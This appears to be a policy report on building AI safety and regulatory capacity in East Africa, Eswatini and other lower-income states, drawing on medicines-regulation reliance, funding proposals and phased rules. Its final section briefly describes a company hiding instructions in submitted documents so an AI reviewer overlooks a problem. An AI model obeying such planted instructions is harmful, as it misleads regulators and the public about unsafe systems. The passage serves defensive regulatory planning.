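| AI Alliance | Launched, with a network for education and research |
| University module on AI | Ministers approved it and asked states to consider using it |
| AI technologies fund | Agreed in principle |
| Centre of excellence | Planned |

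The East African Community's regional AI strategy was still a draft awaiting ministers, Whitehead (2026) reported on 17 November in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, so the word "validated" is easy to misread in coverage of the strategy. ITWeb Africa's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy* reported the validation, and EAC Germany's *EAC in the global AI discourse* described it as the move from ambition to implementation, although investment still had to be found.

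The university module, reported in The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026), is the most concrete product. The German-supported alliance also concentrates on teaching and research, according to *IUCEA Launches East African Community AI Alliance to End Fragmented National Approaches*. Both may eventually produce people who can test AI systems, but neither regulates AI.

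*East African Nations Adopt AI Declaration, Launch Regional Fund* reports that the EAC's science commission and the African Union's development agency gave 16 East African start-ups US$10,000 each. The money came from a separate programme, not the planned fund.

A set of safety tests in Kiswahili would be a good first project for the EAC, because several members use the language and none of them would gain much from building its own. Tattle, an Indian civil society group, has shown that a small organisation can do this kind of work. Dias describes how the group brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others to write about 1,000 test prompts on hate speech and sex crimes. A Kiswahili set would need similar local knowledge, and updates as slang and models changed.

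Regional cooperation on medicines suggests that governments can share documents much more easily than decisions. In *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*, 11 of 12 people involved in regional schemes said it helped to borrow the work of other regions and bodies such as the WHO. Southern African regulators started from WHO guidelines and adopted a common format for applications within a year. East Africa's national authorities still had very different procedures and approval times after ten years of joint work.

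Since 2000, five small island states in the Eastern Caribbean, most of them upper-middle-income, have shared a telecoms body called ECTEL, which provides technical advice and manages radio spectrum while national commissions issue the licences. Pacific governments such as Vanuatu and Solomon Islands, both lower-middle-income, could divide AI work in the same way, with a joint team of engineers and an official in each country with the power to act on the team's findings.

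Overlapping regional bodies can waste the time that pooling is supposed to save. Waitathu reports in *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* that COMESA, a trade bloc that includes Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, is developing its own AI frameworks. Officials from those countries may have to negotiate two sets of regional rules.

### Eswatini's safety centre

Eswatini, a lower-middle-income country with just over a million people, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026. The country's standards authority, ESWASA, runs the centre with AICE Africa, a Kenya-based AI research organisation. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that the partners propose a laboratory that would test AI systems against international standards and African conditions.

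The laboratory does not exist yet. The centre will begin with ESWASA's own operations, including an AI platform to handle standards information, certification and inspections. Training for auditors and regulators will follow. The centre may later certify AI systems, but only once it has reliable test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The Standard reports that the partners also want to produce shared test methods and a report on the state of African AI standards. They plan a summit in Mbabane in July 2027.

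A standards body is a sensible place to start because it already knows how to inspect and certify products. The centre's openness about what certification requires is also a good sign. But AICE Africa is helping to build both the authority's own AI platform and its ability to judge AI, so someone independent should test that platform.

Sharing a laboratory would raise legal problems too. According to Dias, AICE Africa had to use complicated and costly methods to test AI safety without breaking Kenyan data protection law or other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders. Anonymised data could have given similar protection for much less money. Governments that want a regional laboratory may therefore need to agree on how it can use their citizens' data before they buy computers.

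A better measure of the centre's progress than the summit would be a published test of an AI system that people in Eswatini use.

### Relying on another regulator's tests

The WHO encourages medicines regulators to use each other's assessments, a practice called regulatory reliance. A regulator gives "significant weight" to a trusted authority's work but remains responsible for its own decision. The WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises national authorities to concentrate on jobs that no foreign regulator can do for them, such as monitoring side effects and overseeing local factories.

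*Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities* (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024) explains that medicines regulators can rely on other authorities to different degrees. In a verification review, officials confirm that a trusted authority has approved the medicine and that the product is identical. In an abridged review, they don't repeat the scientific checks that others have done, but they consider local conditions such as the climate. A full review covers all the data.

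Relying on assessments done elsewhere can save a lot of time. In *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*, Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2023) found that South Africa's regulator took 446 days to authorise new medicines with an abridged assessment and 619 with a full one. The comparison may overstate the time saved, since applications that came with a foreign report may have been better prepared, and the regulator's own staff helped write the study. In November 2025 Zambia (lower-middle-income) approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days, using a WHO procedure that has led to 1,712 registrations in total.

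The savings have been uneven elsewhere. Reliance reduces the scientific work, but an application can still wait in a queue. Ngum and colleagues report that Tanzania (lower-middle-income) took 13 or 14 days to approve medicines that the WHO had already assessed, while Rwanda averaged 484 days in one year and 90 in another. In Tanzania, abridged reviews of ordinary generic medicines took longer than full reviews in each year from 2020 to 2022.

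An AI regulator would also struggle to confirm that it had the same product that was tested. A medicine's formula normally stays the same until the manufacturer applies to change it, while an AI company can update a model overnight. A local business can also retrain the model or give it new instructions. Dias therefore recommends testing the complete system as well as the model inside it. A ministry that relied on a British test would need to know which version and settings the testers used, and whether the company had changed anything since.

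The ministry would also need the detailed results. South Africa's reviewers relied on unredacted foreign reports, but only 43 of the 72 applications in the study had one for the section on chemistry and manufacturing. AI evaluators may publish only a summary, sometimes for the good reason that the details could help an attacker.

Some AI tests should transfer much better than others. The table is a judgement based on what each test depends on.

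| Test | How well it should transfer | What to repeat locally |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can find software flaws | Well, for the same version | Whether local systems have the repairs |
| How a company manages AI risks | Fairly well | Whether the local office follows the same procedures |
| Whether a model refuses dangerous requests | Partly | The same requests in local languages |
| Bias and hate speech | Poorly | Most of the questions and scoring |
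| Accuracy of a medical tool | Partly | Results for local patients, equipment and records |
| Whether a person can stop a faulty system | Poorly | A trial with local staff and connections |

Translating a test can take more work than it seems, as evaluators in India found. BBQ, a widely used test, looks for stereotypes about race, religion, gender and several other characteristics, but not caste. To adapt it, the evaluators checked the question templates by hand, added some and removed others, and had people confirm that the rest made sense in India. They translated the questions into seven languages with software and had human translators check the results. They also had to design new scoring methods before they could start testing.

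Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle to such tests than many people think, including the practitioners who told Dias that a lack of it was a major problem. Dias gives the example of HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. It spent US$38,001 on access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones, which would add US$39,000 at a rental price of US$2 an hour. The total of US$77,000 is about 7% of the annual cost of a twelve-person safety unit in Kenya, and a small regulator would rarely need to test 30 models. For ordinary tests, salaries are a larger expense than computing, although tests of the most dangerous abilities can cost far more.

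AI also lacks a body that vets the evaluators. PAHO's *WHO designates new WHO listed authorities* (2025) describes how the WHO assesses medicines regulators before recommending that others rely on them. The WHO's list now covers 41 authorities in 38 countries, including Indonesia. A ministry in Lusaka has no comparable authority to tell it whether to trust an AI safety institute's results.

Medical AI may be the best place to begin, since many countries already treat diagnostic software as a medical device. In July 2026 the WHO published an interim list of 12 device regulators that could qualify for listed status (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). IMDRF (2026), a forum of device regulators, recommends reliance, or using another regulator's assessments, to cope with fast-changing products and limited resources. A small health regulator could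 use a listed authority's review of an X-ray tool and spend its own time testing it on patients in two or three local hospitals.

### Money and training from outside

The largest proposal specifically for AI governance in Africa is a US$200 million fund over five years, which the Lawyers Hub and France's development agency suggested in 2026. Divided equally among 54 countries, it would give each about US$740,000 a year, roughly two-thirds of the cost of the Kenyan safety unit. The fund would do more good if it paid for complete teams in fewer places, including some regional teams.

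*East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund* (2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have launched a US$10 billion initiative to speed up AI adoption and create jobs. Two percent of that would match the whole governance fund, so paying for governance may depend less on finding new donors than on what existing donors ask for.

The UN is also setting up a Global Fund for AI to give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a target of US$3 billion in February 2026, though this does not guarantee contributions. Dias wants the fund to make testing a core part of its work. Otherwise, governments could easily spend all of the money on computing centres and training for developers.

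China mainly offers training and a new international body. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists a UN resolution on building AI capacity, China's global action plan and its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In 2024 China also promised ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. These may be useful, but the number of courses does not show whether any attendee can now inspect an AI system.

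The same problem affects programmes run by others. In a brief, Dias describes training that AI Safety Asia gave to officials in Indonesia, an upper-middle-income country. Directors attended for two days, and the managers who carry out policy attended for four. The longer course covered frontier risks as well as discrimination. Dias presents the training as a success but gives no evidence of what the officials did differently afterwards. A funder could find out cheaply by asking each participant to review a real government system six months later.

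Other support goes to research. The University of Cape Town opened a hub for AI safety, peace and security in 2025 with a three-year programme, according to ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025). The hub is one of 13 research labs in the AI for Development programme. A university can design tests that a ministry has no time to develop, but it cannot order a company to fix the problems they reveal.

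Dias suggests that countries start with a national assessment of AI risks, then choose tests that match those risks. Where technical testing is too difficult, governments can check how an organisation manages risk. For example, an inspector can ask who approved a system, whether anyone tested it in the local language and who has the authority to switch it off. These checks need far less machine-learning expertise, but a company with excellent paperwork may still have a dangerous product.

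Outside support can also end suddenly. The WHO department that assesses medicines lost 35 experienced staff during the organisation's restructuring in 2025, after donors cut aid. A country that relies on foreign tests or foreign-funded salaries needs a plan for when they stop. A donor could help by gradually reducing its share of salaries as the government's share rises, with both amounts agreed before anyone is hired.

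### Introducing rules in phases

Phased regulation means starting with a few duties and adding more as the regulator gains experience. Vodacom, a large African phone company, and the law firm Bowmans recommend it in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. According to IT-Online's summary of the paper, they argue that rules should develop alongside institutional capacity and that African countries should agree on common terms and risk categories.

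Vodacom has a commercial interest in this advice. It runs phone and mobile money businesses in several African countries and owns a large stake in Kenya's Safaricom. Slower regulation would postpone some of its costs, and common definitions would make it cheaper to follow the law in several markets. The company had already called for an African approach in *Why Africa needs to take its own approach to responsible AI*. Small start-ups and regulators could benefit from the same policies, so Vodacom's interest is a reason to examine the details closely rather than dismiss the idea.

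The most important detail is what triggers the next phase. If stronger rules wait until the regulator is ready, a government can avoid them indefinitely by never funding it. Fixed dates in the law are safer. Parliament can still postpone them, as the EU did, but only openly. A unit that grows to twelve people might follow the timetable below.

| Start | Duties | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Ministries list the AI systems that affect people's rights or payments; the public gets one address for complaints | 3 |
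| After one year | New public contracts include testing rights; ministries check welfare and health systems before use | 7 |
| After three years | The regulator audits banks and hospitals and can impose fines | 12 |

The order in which a government introduces AI rules should also depend on how easily it could undo a mistake. If the rules for a national face-recognition database are planned for the third phase, the database should not go ahead in the first. The government could either bring the rules forward or postpone the database.

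### Using AI to ease staff shortages

AI tools could take over some of a regulator's routine work. A small AI office could use a model to summarise a supplier's technical documents, translate complaints or write code for a test. The use of AI in regulatory work was one of three main topics when the world's medicines regulators met in Amsterdam in October 2025, according to their international coalition (ICMRA, 2026).

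Suppose an office receives 600 complaints a month, 50 of them serious, and each complaint takes an official 20 minutes to read. Reading them all takes 200 hours, more than one person works in a month. Now suppose an AI tool marks 60 complaints as urgent, of which 45 are serious and 15 are false alarms. Officials read those 60, plus a random fifth of the remaining 540.

| | Officials read everything | AI sorts first |
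|---|---|---|
| Complaints that officials read | 600 | 168 |
| Hours of reading | 200 | 56 |
| Serious complaints they would miss, on average | 0 | 4 |

The tool saves 144 hours, but four serious complaints go unread. The office could miss fewer by reading a larger sample or by letting people ask for a human to review their complaint. Officials should also check each language separately, because a tool that works well in English may miss most of the serious complaints in a language it handles badly. The office needs the random sample because without it nobody would know that the tool was missing anything.

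An official who uses AI to draft a rule has to open every source and confirm that it supports the text. South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy, which contained invented references, after only 16 days, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Checking the sources in a long policy may take a day, but that is still much less time than writing the policy from scratch.

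Free software can automate parts of AI testing. Dias lists Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, Project Moonshot from Singapore and Petri from Anthropic. Many such tests use one model to grade another's answers, which saves a lot of reading. But if both models misunderstand the same Kiswahili insult, the grader will pass an answer that a Kenyan would find threatening. Native speakers need to mark a sample of answers without seeing the model's grades, and the office should rely on the grader only where its grades mostly match theirs.

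A regulator that uses AI also has to manage the risks of doing so. Complaints contain personal information, so sending them to a foreign chatbot may break the law that the office is supposed to uphold. Running a downloadable model on the government's own computers would avoid this, though someone has to maintain it. A company could also hide instructions in its documents to make an AI reviewer overlook a problem. Officials should therefore use AI summaries to decide where to look, and read the original evidence before they clear a system or impose a fine.
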